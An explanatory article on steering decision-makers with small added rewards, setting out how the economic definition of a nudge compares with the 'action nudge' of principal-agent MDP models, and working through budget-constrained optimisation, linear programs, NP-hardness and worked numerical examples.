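# Nudging decision-makers with small added rewards: the optimisation problem, the evidence and the ethics

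## What is a nudge, and how can it be a payment?

In behavioural economics, a nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that makes people more likely to pick one option, without removing any option or changing its price much. A standard example is making a pension plan the default. Computer scientists have since also used the word for a reward that one party offers another, at the moment of choosing, for taking a particular action. They study how a party with a limited budget should place these rewards to steer a person or a machine through a series of decisions. The two meanings only partly overlap, and evidence about one often does not apply to the other.

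A customer at an online shop puts a pair of shoes in the basket but stops at the delivery page. The shop can now show a coupon that takes two dollars off if the customer buys at once. *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers* (Yu and Ho, 2022) uses a retailer's decision about whether and when to offer a coupon as one of the motivating cases for its model of steering.

The shop is the *principal*, the party that adds rewards to influence another's choices. It wants the sale but cannot make the purchase itself. The customer is the *agent*, the party that chooses. The customer's situation at a given moment (browsing, on the delivery page, gone) is the *state*, and buying, looking further and leaving are the *actions*. Every action brings the agent a *reward*, which can be negative, and then moves the agent to another state with some probability. For example, a customer who leaves may return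 tomorrow or never. Together, the states, actions, probabilities of moving and rewards form a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. Yu and Ho's version runs for a fixed number of steps and has two sets of rewards, because the same purchase has a different value for the customer than for the shop.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The agent chooses among actions by comparing their *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent expects from taking it now and following its policy afterwards. Suppose that buying the shoes now is worth 4 dollars to the customer, over and above the price, and that leaving is worth 5.50 dollars, since the customer hopes to find them cheaper elsewhere. The customer leaves. With the coupon, buying is worth 6 dollars, so the customer buys. Only a coupon worth more than 1.50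 dollars changes the decision. In symbols, the agent in state s at time t picks the action a with the largest value of Q(s, a, t) + c(s, a, t), where c is the payment and is never negative. Yu and Ho call this payment an *action nudge*. Deciding how to spread such payments over many states and steps within a budget is itself an optimisation problem.

### The definition that leaves payments out

Thaler and Sunstein (2008), in *Nudge*, define a nudge as any aspect of the choice architecture (the context in which people decide) that changes behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". The intervention must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a school cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. At Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam, the authorities etched the image of a fly into the urinals to get men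 to aim better without paying them, and spillage fell by 80 percent in the staff's trials.

Thaler and Sunstein also describe a nudge as any factor that significantly alters what *Humans* do but that *Econs* would ignore. Econs are the perfectly rational people of economics textbooks, and Humans are everybody else. A tax on candy makes both buy less of it, but changing the order in which a shop displays its goods affects only what Humans buy. The shoe coupon fails this test. An Econ who values buying at 4 dollars and leaving at 5.50 would take the two-dollar coupon too, because it raises the value of buying to 6 dollars.

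Later writers in this tradition have kept the exclusion. In a more recent article, Sunstein counts reminders, warnings, default rules and GPS directions as nudges, and says that subsidies and taxes are not. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) apply the same limit to AI agents in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, where nothing that noticeably changes economic incentives can be a nudge.

### Why the word travelled, and whether it fits

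Yu and Ho do not justify their use of the word "nudge". They use it first as a verb, for what a coupon does to a shopper, and later as the name of the payment. The payment does resemble an ordinary nudge, such as the arrangement of a shelf, in that it reaches people at the point of decision. It is also optional, since c is never negative. No action becomes worse, and a customer who ignores the coupon can still do everything that was possible before. The payment also tends to be small, because a principal who knows the agent's Q-values has no reason to offer more than the gap between them.

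The last of these resemblances is the weakest. A customer who would need 40 dollars to choose differently has a gap of 40 dollars, and a payment of that size is still an action nudge in the model, where only the budget limits how large a payment can be.

The best support for the wide usage comes from Thaler and Sunstein's own book. In their NUDGES mnemonic for good choice architecture, the N stands for "iNcentives". Their chapter "A Dozen Nudges" includes a health insurer that awards customers who exercise "Vitality Bucks", exchangeable for airline tickets or electronics, and a programme in which several cities paid teenage mothers a dollar for each day they were not pregnant again. Thaler and Sunstein explain the second case partly by salience, meaning how noticeable a small recurring payment is. But a dollar a day comes to 365 dollars a year, which a teenage mother may well find significant,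 and their definition rules out significant economic incentives. The list shows that the inventors of the term applied it loosely, but it does not establish that their definition covers payments.

Much of the trouble comes from the word "significantly". Hansen (2016), in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, points out that a 5-cent charge for a plastic bag passes as a nudge in this literature while a 5-dollar tax on the same bag would not, and asks what the objective difference is. A threshold in dollars would be arbitrary, so Hansen separates an incentive from how it is structured. For example, a researcher with 500 dollars who wants 500 people to answer a survey can pay each of them a dollar or give each a ticket in a draw for a 500-dollar tablet computer. The expected value is a dollar either way, so an Econ would be indifferent. Humans respond more to the ticket, partly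 because they overrate small probabilities and perhaps because a ticket feels like a gift. On Hansen's account, the dollar is an incentive and the lottery format is the nudge. His revised definition drops "significantly" and requires that a nudge work independently of any change in incentives, whether in money, time, trouble or social sanctions. Oliver (2012), in *A nudge too far?*, takes the compatible view that payments for healthy behaviour count as nudges only if they meet a strict set of requirements.

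Under Hansen's rule, the coupon's two dollars are an incentive. Showing them on the delivery page, just as the customer hesitates, is a nudge to the extent that it moves customers more than the same money would move an Econ. The action nudge in the mathematical model is an incentive by construction, because it is added to the sum that the agent maximises. Real offers mix incentive and information. When Yu and Ho tried action nudges on people, each offer came as a message about a possible bonus for moving in a certain direction, and they suspected that the extra information itself made people more likely to comply.

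Calling a payment a "nudge" is harmless within the model, but elsewhere it may lead readers to apply conclusions from research on defaults and shelf arrangements, such as that nudges cost almost nothing or don't change payoffs. To avoid this confusion, we use *choice-architecture nudge* for a change in how options appear that leaves the options and their payoffs essentially the same, and *action nudge* for a payment.

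### Four ways to influence a choice

A principal who wants an agent to choose differently can change the presentation of the options, the information the agent receives, the rewards before the agent starts, or the reward for one action at the moment of choice.

| Method | In the shop | What changes for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changing presentation | The shoes appear at the top of the page | How the options look |
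| Changing information | The page adds a true statement about how long the soles last | What the agent believes about its rewards |
| Changing rewards in advance (*reward modification*) | The shop announces a loyalty scheme | The rewards with which the agent plans |
| Paying at the moment of choice (*action nudge*) | A coupon appears on the delivery page | The reward for one action now |

The border between presentation and information is disputed. Hansen quotes Sunstein as holding that providing information is certainly a nudge, but disagrees, because an Econ who lacks a fact will also act on it once told. In Hansen's view a reminder is different, because it works by making salient something the person already knew, which an Econ with perfect memory would not need.

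Both of these methods differ more sharply from payments, and the difference is clear in the mathematics. Frey and Ethayarajh describe a common formal model of nudges, Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender decides what signals a receiver will see. The sender shifts the receiver's beliefs without changing the available actions or their payoffs. An action nudge instead changes a payoff without changing the agent's beliefs about the future.

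Reward modification and the action nudge both change payoffs, but they reach the agent at different times. A customer who knows about a loyalty scheme can plan a month of shopping around it, whereas the coupon comes as a surprise and, in Yu and Ho's model, does not change the customer's expectations of later rewards. This is a strong assumption, because customers who learn that hesitation brings coupons may start to hesitate on purpose, and the shop has then in effect changed their rewards in advance. Reward modification can lower a reward as well as raise it, at a cost equal to the size of the change, and one redesign can serve many agents. An action nudge can only add to a reward, and the principal pays for it again with every agent.

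Research on steering covers these methods unevenly. Tests of the MDP model concern rewards. In Yu and Ho's experiment with 300 online workers, one group had rewards modified in advance and another was offered payments at the moment of choice. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) presents a later model with rewards set in advance, in which a "leader" distributes a limited stock of rewards over certain states for a "follower" to find. Engineers use the vocabulary even more loosely. *Optimal policy design for innovation diffusion* (2025) and *Fairness-aware design of nudging policies under stochasticity and prejudices* (2026) both use "nudging policies" for measures that spend a finite budget to speed up the adoption of an innovation, and the first explicitly treats these policies as short-term and long-term incentives.

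Studies of AI agents, by contrast, have looked mainly at presentation and information. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) compares how people and systems built on large language models choose when, for example, one option is the default. Frey and Ethayarajh examine the text of product listings that such systems read. Neither study offers the system an extra reward for picking a particular option. As for side effects, research on crowding out, in which an added reward weakens an existing motive, concerns payments. Research on spillovers, which are effects on behaviour that an intervention did not target, covers both payments and choice-architecture nudges. The debate over whether nudges manipulate people developed around presentation, so its arguments do not necessarily apply to a coupon.

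Measuring the separate and combined effects of payments and choice-architecture nudges requires distinguishing between them, but few studies test the two side by side. *When Incentives and Nudges Meet* (2025) did so in an experiment on budgets for undervalued policies, with 490 participants. The share who allocated any money was 49 percent in the control group, 65 percent with an incentive, 62 percent with a nudge and 81 percent with both. The combined effect was roughly the sum of the separate effects.

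### From gold stars to biased agents

Researchers studied the mathematics of such payments before the current name came into use. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) called the problem *policy teaching*. For example, a teacher gives gold stars for correct work, parents allow more television to a child who comes home after school, or a firm offers discounts. In each case, an interested party wants the agent to follow a different policy but can offer only limited rewards. Zhang and Parkes attached the rewards to the states of an MDP, ruled out punishments and capped the total reward that the interested party could expect to give. The agent then replanned using the sum of the old and new rewards, so this is a case of reward modification. A companion paper, *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009), studied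 the narrower task of inducing one policy that the interested party has chosen beforehand.

Also in 2009, Zhang, Chen and Parkes's *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* widened the question to *environment design*, in which the interested party can make limited changes of any kind to the agent's surroundings. For example, a website can make uploading easier, and someone who wants to redirect a robot can put an obstacle in its way or change the lighting. Changing how options are presented and adding payments are both forms of environment design. The older economic theory of principals and agents is similar in spirit, but it deals largely with contracts for cases where the principal cannot see what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues mostly assume that the principal sees the agent's decisions but may not know the preferences behind them.

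*Incentive Design for Adaptive Agents* (Chen, Kung and colleagues, 2011) describes a forerunner of the action nudge. At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest sum of believed value and incentive, and the principal pays only if the agent takes the action that carries the incentive. The agent's beliefs can change with experience, so one payment can have a lasting effect. Suppose the agent values the principal's preferred action at 2 and the alternative at 3, and its value for whichever it tries first will rise to 10. Without a payment, the agent tries the alternative and stays with it, and a later incentive of 2 would not change its choice. Offered in the first round, the same incentive lifts the preferred action's total to 4, so the agent tries it, comes to value it at 10 and keeps choosing it without further payment.

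Zhang and Parkes assumed an agent that solves its planning problem perfectly. Yu and Ho let the agent be biased about time, using a function d(t) for the weight it now gives to a reward t steps ahead. For the standard rational agent, d(t) = γ^t with γ at most 1, so each extra step of delay reduces the reward's weight by the same proportion. A *short-sighted agent* discounts in this way up to a horizon of τ steps and gives later rewards no weight. With τ = 0, it considers only the immediate reward. For example, a loyalty scheme that pays out after the fifth purchase does not influence a customer whose horizon ends at the second.

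*Present bias* is extra weight on immediate rewards, and it makes plans change as the moment of choice arrives. Yu and Ho write that most people would rather have 11 dollars in 101 days than 10 dollars in 100 days, yet many of them will take 10 dollars now over 11 tomorrow. A standard agent never switches like this, because the 11 dollars always come one day later and so it compares 10 with 11γ whether the first date is today or far off. Yu and Ho therefore use hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), with a larger k for a stronger bias. If k = 1 and t is in days, tomorrow's 11 dollars are worth 5.50 today, so the agent takes the 10 dollars. When the same choice is 100 days away, the 10 dollars are worth 10/101, or 0.099, and the 11 dollars are worth 11/102, or 0.108, so the agent prefers the 11 dollars. Because of such reversals, the model has to track what the agent now believes it will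 do later separately from what it does when the time comes.

Present bias also makes the coupon partly a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense. Suppose two customers each face a gap of 1.50 between leaving and buying. Both would buy with the immediate coupon, but the shop replaces it with a two-dollar credit that arrives tomorrow. A patient customer with γ = 0.99 values the credit at 1.98 dollars and still buys, while a present-biased customer with k = 1 values it at 1 dollar and leaves. By Hansen's division, the two dollars are the incentive for both customers, and the timing is an additional nudge for the second.

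## How is choosing nudges under a budget written as an optimisation problem?

A principal with a limited budget has to work out where added rewards will do it the most good. Yu and Ho write this down as two optimisation problems, one for reward modification and one for action nudges, with the same quantity to maximise in both. Let Rp(s, a) be what the principal earns when the agent takes action a in state s, and let p(s, t) be the probability that the agent is in state s at time t. If the agent follows the policy π, the principal can expect to earn

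Σ p(s, t) · Rp(s, π(s, t)), summed over all states s and times t.

The agent's policy affects this sum by determining what the principal earns in each state and by changing the probabilities p(s, t), because an action now influences which states the agent reaches later. The principal's spending does not appear in the sum and matters only through the budget B.

### Changing rewards in advance

In reward modification, the principal picks a number c(s, a) for every combination of state and action. The agent then plans with the reward Ra(s, a) + c(s, a) instead of its original reward Ra(s, a). The sizes of these changes may add up to no more than the budget:

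Σ |c(s, a)| ≤ B, summed over all states and actions.

This is a *bilevel* problem, in which one optimisation sits inside another. To judge a set of changes, the principal must know which policy the agent would adopt in response, and that policy is the solution to the agent's own planning problem. A computer can solve this inner problem fairly easily by *backward induction*. It starts at the last step, where the best action is the one with the largest immediate reward, and works back one step at a time, using the values of later states to rank the actions in earlier ones. But it has to do this again for every set of changes the principal considers.

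Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, study a closely related problem in which the principal can only raise rewards. In one of their examples, an agent chooses a route through a small network. The agent's favourite route is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the principal. A second route is worth 7 to the agent and 3.5 to the principal, and the principal's favourite is worth 6 to the agent and 5 to the principal. With a budget of 1, the principal does best by adding a bonus of 1 to the second route, which raises the principal's earnings from 2 to 3.5. To earn 5, the principal would need a budget of 2.

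The agent's behaviour changes abruptly as the rewards change. Suppose one action is worth 1 to the agent and 0 to the principal, and a second is worth 0 to the agent and 1 to the principal. A bonus of 1 on the second action makes the agent willing to switch, but a bonus of 0.99 has no effect. A principal that adjusts the rewards in small steps therefore cannot tell when it is close to changing the agent's choice. Because the principal has to choose the rewards and anticipate the agent's policy at the same time, the problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case.

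### The price of a nudge

With action nudges, as described above, the agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a, t) + c(s, a, t). The Q-values come from its original plan, which includes no payments. The budget limits what the principal expects to pay:

Σ p(s, t) · c(s, π(s, t), t) ≤ B, summed over all states and times.

In this formula, π is the policy the agent follows when nudged. An offer the agent turns down uses none of the budget, and an offer in a state the agent seldom reaches uses little of it.

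This problem is also bilevel and NP-hard as it stands, but Yu and Ho find a way around the inner optimisation. Suppose that the agent would choose action a by itself and the principal wants action a′ instead. The agent is willing to switch as soon as Q(s, a′, t) + c(s, a′, t) is at least as large as Q(s, a, t). The smallest payment that achieves this is

c(s, a′, t) = Q(s, a, t) − Q(s, a′, t).

This is the price of the nudge. It is 1.50 dollars for the customer who valued leaving at 5.50 dollars and buying the shoes at 4. A payment on any third action could only raise the price of a′. The action the agent would choose without a nudge has a price of zero. Ben-Porat and colleagues note that this price is the advantage function from reinforcement learning, with the opposite sign.

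The added reward needed to change an agent's choice depends on its Q-values, and therefore on how it weighs the future. Suppose a gym session gives the agent a reward of −1 now and 4 two steps later, while skipping it gives 0. An agent that weighs all rewards equally values the session at 3 and needs no added reward. A short-sighted agent that looks only one step ahead counts just the −1, so it needs an added reward of 1. A present-biased agent with k = 10 values the later reward at 4/21, or about 0.19, so it needs 0.81. The last two agents would gain from the session even without the added reward, which offsets a loss they see only because they undervalue the later reward.

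### From prices to a linear program

Payments do not change the Q-values in this model, so the principal can calculate every price before the agent starts. It can then treat the choice of action as its own. In each state it selects an action, earns Rp(s, a) and pays the price of that action. The problem is now a *constrained MDP*, an MDP in which a single decision-maker maximises one total while keeping another within a limit.

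Yu and Ho solve the constrained MDP with a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns are the probabilities φ(s, a, t) that the agent is in state s at time t and takes action a. In the table, P(s′, a, s) is the probability that action a moves the agent from state s′ to state s.

| Part of the program | Formula | Meaning |
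|---|---|---|
| Objective | Maximise Σ Rp(s, a) · φ(s, a, t) | The principal earns as much as possible on average |
| Budget | Σ c(s, a, t) · φ(s, a, t) ≤ B | Expected payments stay within the budget |
| Start | Σ φ(s, a, 0) = p(s, 0), summed over actions | The agent starts in each state with the right probability |
| Flow | Σ P(s′, a, s) · φ(s′, a, t), summed over s′ and a, equals Σ φ(s, a, t + 1), summed over a | The probability of arriving in a state equals the probability of acting there at the next step |
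| Sign | φ(s, a, t) ≥ 0 | No probability is negative |

The program is linear because each unknown, φ(s, a, t), is the probability of being in state s and taking action a at time t. If the unknowns were instead the probabilities of each action in each state, the chance of reaching a later state would involve products of unknowns. To recover a policy, the principal divides φ(s, a, t) by the sum of φ over all actions in that state at that time. The simulations in the paper use a grid of 100 squares with four moves and 20 steps, which gives about 8,000 unknowns. Standard software can easily solve a program of this size.

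The solution may split the probability in one state between two actions. Yu and Ho's rule is to offer the price of every action for which φ is positive, so the agent can face two offers at once. But both offers leave the agent equally well off, so it may not choose between them in the proportions given by the solution. It is safer for the principal to pick one action at random in those proportions and offer only its price. The principal seldom has to do this. Yu and Ho show that there is a solution in which multiple offers are infrequent, and because the program adds only one budget constraint to an ordinary MDP, it is always enough to mix two actions in one state at one time.

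### A worked example with two states

For example, an agent makes a single choice in either state A or state B, which are equally likely. Without a nudge, it earns the principal nothing. In state A, moving the agent to the principal's preferred action takes an added reward of 3 and earns the principal 5. In state B, it takes an added reward of 1 and earns the principal 3. The principal's budget limits the expected added reward to 1.

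Let x and y be the probabilities with which the principal nudges the agent in A and in B. The expected gain is 2.5x + 1.5y, and the expected payment, 1.5x + 0.5y, cannot exceed 1. Each unit of money buys a gain of 3 in B but only 5/3 in A, so the principal should start with B. Nudging in B every time uses half the budget, and the other half is enough to nudge in A one time in three, because 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5. The expected gain is then 1.5 + 2.5/3, or about 2.33. In the linear program, the preferred action has a φ of 1/6 in A and 1/2 in B, and the remaining 1/3 is the probability that the agent is in A and does as it likes.

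If the principal may not randomise, it has to nudge always or never in each state. Nudging in A alone would cost 1.5, which is over the budget. The principal can therefore nudge only in B, which gains 1.5 and leaves half the budget unspent. So deterministic rules do not suffice for constrained MDPs in general, though there are exceptions. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (Savas, Gupta and Topcu, 2020) considers a principal with no budget limit that wants the agent to reach a target, such as buying a certain set of products, with the highest possible probability and at the lowest expected cost. When the principal knows the agent's rewards, a deterministic rule can always achieve that probability at an expected cost arbitrarily close to the lowest.

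If the objective leaves out payments, the optimal plan can pay more for a nudge than the nudge earns. Suppose that in the example the agent's move in A earned the principal only 2 instead of 5, and that the budget were 2, enough to nudge every time in both states. The optimal plan would still pay 3 in A to earn 2, because the model gives unspent money no value. This makes sense for a department that loses whatever it does not spend by the end of the year, but not for a shop that wants to make a profit. Hu and Tao (2026), in *Optimal Robust Subsidy Policies for Irrational Agent in Principal-Agent MDPs*, study a principal that maximises its own return. They prove that with a perfectly rational agent, the best subsidy leads to the policy with the highest combined utility for the two parties. The likely reason is that a principal that exactly covers the agent's loss keeps its own gain minus that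 loss, so it benefits only from changes where its gain is larger than the agent's loss.

### Rewards offered and payments expected

In Yu and Ho's paper, the budget for reward modification covers every change in every state, including states the agent never visits, while the budget for action nudges covers the average payment. Ben-Porat and colleagues also count every bonus on offer, and they point out that the agent may never collect the full amount.

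The difference grows with the number of states the agent might visit. In another of their examples, chance sends the agent to one of N states, each with probability 1/N, and in each state the principal must offer a certain sum to change the agent's choice. If that sum is 1 in every state, changing the choice in all N states takes a budget of N when the budget must cover every offer, but only 1 when it must cover the expected payout, because the agent will collect exactly 1.

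A principal might also want a limit on what it pays in any single run. For the two-state example, the three kinds of limit give these results:

| What the limit applies to | Limit needed to nudge always in both states | Best expected gain with a limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards offered | 4 | 1.5 |
| The payment in any single run | 3 | 1.5 |
| The expected payment | 2 | 2.33, or 1.5 without randomising |

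Counting offers can give a smaller figure than counting payments. In Yu and Ho's reward modification, c(s, a) does not depend on time, so a bonus of 1 on an action the agent repeats 20 times uses only 1 unit of the budget. That is appropriate for a new badge on a website, which costs the same however many times users earn it. If the bonus is cash, the principal pays 20.

An expected budget, by contrast, allows the principal to overspend in a particular case. Under the optimal plan in the two-state example, the principal pays 3 with probability 1/6, 1 with probability 1/2 and nothing with probability 1/3. The average payment equals the budget of 1, but one payment in six, on average, is three times that. This might matter to a parent with one child, but it hardly matters to a shop with many customers, because total payments to 1,000 independent customers would average 1,000 with a standard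 deviation of about 32.

These differences make it hard to compare the cost of the two methods. In their simulations, Yu and Ho plot budgets of up to twice the best attainable payoff for reward modification, but only up to a fifth of that payoff for action nudges, and remark that action nudges seem more cost-efficient. Part of that advantage arises because the reward-modification budget includes changes that the agent never encounters, while the action-nudge budget does not. The comparison also depends on the number of agents. If a single redesign for all agents cost 2 and nudging cost 0.2 per agent, the redesign would be cheaper for more than ten agents.

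### When two actions tie

An agent is indifferent between complying and its original choice when the added reward exactly offsets what it gives up by complying. Yu and Ho assume that the principal can break such ties however it prefers. They concede that the assumption seems strong, but say that adding an arbitrarily small amount to the reward approximately satisfies it.

Savas and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that the agent resolves ties against the principal. In their simplest example, staying put is worth 0 to the agent and moving to the target is worth −1. A payment of 1 creates a tie, so the agent stays. Any payment above 1 makes the agent move, however small the excess, so the problem has no exact minimum. Savas and colleagues therefore look for a solution whose cost is within some small ε of the lower limit.

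A tie can also cost the principal money without endangering its goal. In a second example, the principal offers 2 for an action that reaches the target at once and 2 for another that works half the time, with the agent trying again after each failure. The agent values both actions equally and will reach the target either way. But the second action takes two attempts on average, and the principal pays for each, so its expected cost is 4 instead of 2.

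If an agent does not foresee payments, adding one cent to each nudge settles every tie and costs at most 20 cents over 20 steps. An agent that knows all the bonuses in advance also plans for the extra cents, so it might give up one cent now to reach states where it can collect two. Ben-Porat and colleagues solve this by doubling the extra with each step back from the end. The last choice earns an extra δ, the one before it 2δ, then 4δ and so on. Each extra exceeds the sum of all later ones (for example, 4 is more than 2 + 1), so the agent can never gain by giving up an earlier extra for later ones. In theory δ can be as small as the principal likes, but if the smallest possible payment is one cent, the extra for the first of 20 choices is 2^19 cents, or 5,242.88 dollars. Much smaller extras are often enough, but the doubling scheme works in every MDP in which the agent never returns to an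 earlier state.

People may not respond to a small margin as sharply as either assumption implies. In *Reward Advancement*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2019) model travellers who choose each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, so that better actions are more likely but never certain. In their illustration, a direct bus is worth 4 to a passenger, and a bus followed by the subway is worth 1. A discount worth 3 on the second route closes the gap and splits passengers evenly between the routes. By the same formula, moving 90 percent of passengers to the second route would take a discount of about 5.2, which is the gap of 3 plus ln 9, or about 2.2. No finite discount would persuade them all. With agents like these, a nudge just large enough to close the gap, as in Yu and Ho, achieves compliance only half the time when there are two options.

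Wu and colleagues also study the reverse problem, in which they fix the policy the principal wants and look for the smallest rewards that produce it. Infinitely many reward schemes produce the same policy, because adding the same amount to the value of every action in a state does not change the probability of choosing each one. For example, adding 1 to the first route and 4 to the second gives the same even split as adding 3 to the second alone, but uses more reward.

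### Payments the agent does not foresee

Yu and Ho assume that nudges don't change the agent's expectations of later rewards. This holds automatically for an agent that considers only immediate rewards, like the one in Savas and colleagues' main model. For an agent that looks further ahead, it holds only if the agent is unaware of the payments to come. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by contrast, the principal's rule for making payments modifies the agent's reward function and so becomes part of the MDP in which the agent plans.

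The assumption matters less than it seems to if the agent is consistent, meaning that it doesn't change its plans as the moment of choice arrives. Suppose such an agent knows about every payment in advance, and each payment equals the price of the nudge. At the last step, it can take either its favourite action or the target action plus a payment equal to the difference in value. The two options are worth the same, so the payment doesn't change the value of being in that state. At the step before, every action therefore leads to states with unchanged values, so the Q-values and prices are unchanged too. The same argument applies at each step back to the first, so the agent has no reason to change any earlier choice. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove a version of this result.

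For a consistent agent that does not discount, the expected payments therefore add up to what the agent loses on average by following the principal's policy instead of its own. With a budget of B, the principal can have whichever policy it likes best among those where this loss is at most B. In the route example, the agent's best route is worth 8 to it, so routes worth 7 and 6 need budgets of 1 and 2.

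The result no longer holds if the principal pays too much. Suppose the shoe customer could also close the website one page earlier, which is worth 5.60 dollars to them because it saves typing in an address. If the customer foresees a coupon of exactly 1.50 dollars on the delivery page, going there is worth 5.50 dollars, so closing the site early is still better. If the coupon is 2 dollars, the delivery page is worth 6 dollars, and the customer goes there to collect it. The extra 50 cents has changed a choice that the shop was not trying to influence. A shop that offers everyone the same coupon will overpay every customer who would have accepted less.

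Even the best contract may overpay the agent in some states when the principal cannot observe the agent's action and has to reward results instead, a problem known as *moral hazard*. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a far-sighted agent may then take a worse action now to reach those states. The principal can also use such a surplus. According to *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024), a principal that commits itself in advance can do better by threatening to reduce payments if the agent strays from certain paths. The threat works only if the agent looks ahead and the payments more than cover its loss, since otherwise it would be no worse off without them.

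For biased agents, even exact payments can change earlier choices. Suppose a present-biased agent with k = 1 will choose tomorrow between 10 dollars at once and 12 dollars a day later. The 12 dollars will then be worth 6 to the agent, so the principal will have to pay 4 to make it wait. Seen from today, the 10 dollars are worth 5, while the payment and the 12 dollars together are worth 4/2 + 12/3, or 6. If the agent knows about the payment today, it will give up an alternative worth 5.50 to reach tomorrow's choice, which it would not do if the payment were a surprise. Short-sighted agents can also change their earlier choices, because they may see a payment coming before they see the loss it compensates for. Yu and Ho designed their model for biased agents like these, so it depends on the payments being a surprise.

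## How hard is the problem, and what if the agent is poorly known?

A principal that sets rewards in advance has to choose which of the agent's decisions to target, because the budget usually covers only some of them. It can't split the budget into small bonuses for every decision, because a bonus smaller than the agent's loss from changing its decision has no effect. The best choice is therefore hard to compute, even for a principal that knows the agent perfectly. In practice, the principal often doesn't know the agent's rewards or how far ahead the agent looks.

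### Why a budget makes the problem hard

In the knapsack problem, a hiker must choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that reward modification is NP-hard by turning each item into one of N equally likely states, as in their example above. In each state, the agent can do nothing, which is worth 0 to both parties, or do what the principal wants, which lowers the agent's reward by the item's weight and raises the principal's by the item's value. The weight limit becomes the budget. A fast method for every reward modification problem would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

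For example, suppose there are three equally likely states. Complying costs the agent 6 in state A and 5 in each of B and C, and it earns the principal 9 in A and 7 in each of B and C. The budget for all offers is 10. State A has the best ratio of gain to cost, but paying for it leaves only 4, which is not enough for B or C. The principal should skip A and pay for B and C, which raises its expected gain from 9/3 = 3 to 14/3, or about 4.67. With three states the principal can compare every possible set of states to pay for, but with 50 there are about 10^15 sets.

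The linear program for action nudges avoids this difficulty because the principal can nudge in a fraction of cases. As in the two-state example above, the principal can choose nudges in order of gain per unit of budget until the budget runs out.

Limiting the expected payment does not by itself make the problem easy. Zhang and Parkes had already proved the problem hard under such a budget in 2008, using the knapsack problem. Their agent considers the items one after another and takes or leaves each. Nothing happens by chance, so the expected payment is what the principal actually pays, and rewards fixed in advance cannot make the agent take an item only some of the time.

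The route example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, in which a bonus of 1 raises the principal's earnings from 2 to 3.5, shows that the position of a bonus matters too. The agent starts at s0 and turns left or right twice:

| Route | Worth to the agent | Worth to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Left to s1, then right to s4 (the agent's default) | 8 | 2 |
| Left to s1, then left to s3 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Right to s2, then right to s5 | 6 | 5 |

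The bonus belongs on the left turn at s1, where the default route and the better route separate. It raises the better route to 8, equal to the default, and the agent breaks the tie in the principal's favour. A bonus of 1 on the first left turn would raise the default to 9 and the better route to 8, so the agent would stay with its default. The paper's text puts the bonus at s3, but this must be a misprint for s1, because the route ends at s3 and the agent has no choice left to make.

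A problem with no randomness is easy if the routes form a tree, because each route has its own end point and the principal can check them all. It becomes hard when routes can rejoin, as they do at s4, which the agent can also reach through s2. The simulations by Ben-Porat and colleagues use five layers of ten states, with ten actions in each state, which gives 100,000 routes.

Either of two changes to the task removes the difficulty. The first is to fix the policy the principal wants. Zhang and colleagues show that a linear program can then find the rewards, so the hard part is choosing among the policies that the budget allows. The second is to drop the budget and subtract payments from the principal's earnings. If the agent is rational, the principal then does best with the policy that has the highest combined value, as in Hu and Tao's result above, and finding that policy is an ordinary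 planning problem. But Zhang and Parkes show that the problem is NP-hard again if the principal subtracts payments and also has a budget.

### Exact and approximate methods

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and several methods work well on particular kinds of problem. In the table, H is the number of steps, and α and ε are small numbers that the principal chooses.

| Method | Where it applies | Guarantee |
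|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | Rational agents | Finds the best scheme, but the time needed may grow exponentially |
| Softmax relaxation | Rational and biased agents | The error in the agent's Q-values shrinks exponentially as a parameter β grows, but the scheme may not be the best one |
| STAR | Rational agents in tree-shaped problems, with or without chance | Earns at least the best result for budget B while using at most B(1 + α) |
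| DFAR | Rational agents in problems without chance | Finds the best scheme if all rewards are multiples of ε, and otherwise comes within Hε of it with a budget of B + Hε |

Zhang and Parkes's mixed-integer program has a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, which records whether the agent takes that action under the new rewards. Standard software can search the combinations and rule out many at once. Zhang and Parkes report that their method, which also has to learn the agent's rewards, handles problems with 20 states and 5 actions.

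Yu and Ho instead smooth out the agent's abrupt switch between actions. In their relaxed problem, the agent chooses like the travellers in Wu and colleagues' model, but with probabilities proportional to e^(βQ). Suppose Q is 1 higher for the agent's preferred action than for the alternative. With β = 3, the probability that the agent switches is 5 percent without a bonus, 18 percent with a bonus of 0.5 and 50 percent with a bonus of 1. In the original problem, this probability stays at zero until the bonus reaches 1. With the smooth version, the principal can see whether a small change in rewards helps. Yu and Ho's algorithm repeatedly picks a state and an action at random, calculates how changing the reward there would affect the principal's earnings, and adjusts that reward slightly to increase them.

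A larger β brings the relaxed agent closer to the real one, but it also brings back the abrupt switch. With β = 20, the agent in the example switches without a bonus about two times in a billion, and a small bonus has almost no visible effect. Yu and Ho use β = 3 and report that small values are enough in their simulations. Their proof covers the error in the Q-values, but does not show that the algorithm finds the best scheme. The algorithm may stop at a scheme that no small change improves, even if a very different one would be better. The relaxation can also make a bonus that is slightly too small look effective. With β = 3, a bonus of 0.9 seems to work 43 percent of the time, but an agent that always picks its best action ignores it, so it is sensible to test the final scheme on the original model of the agent.

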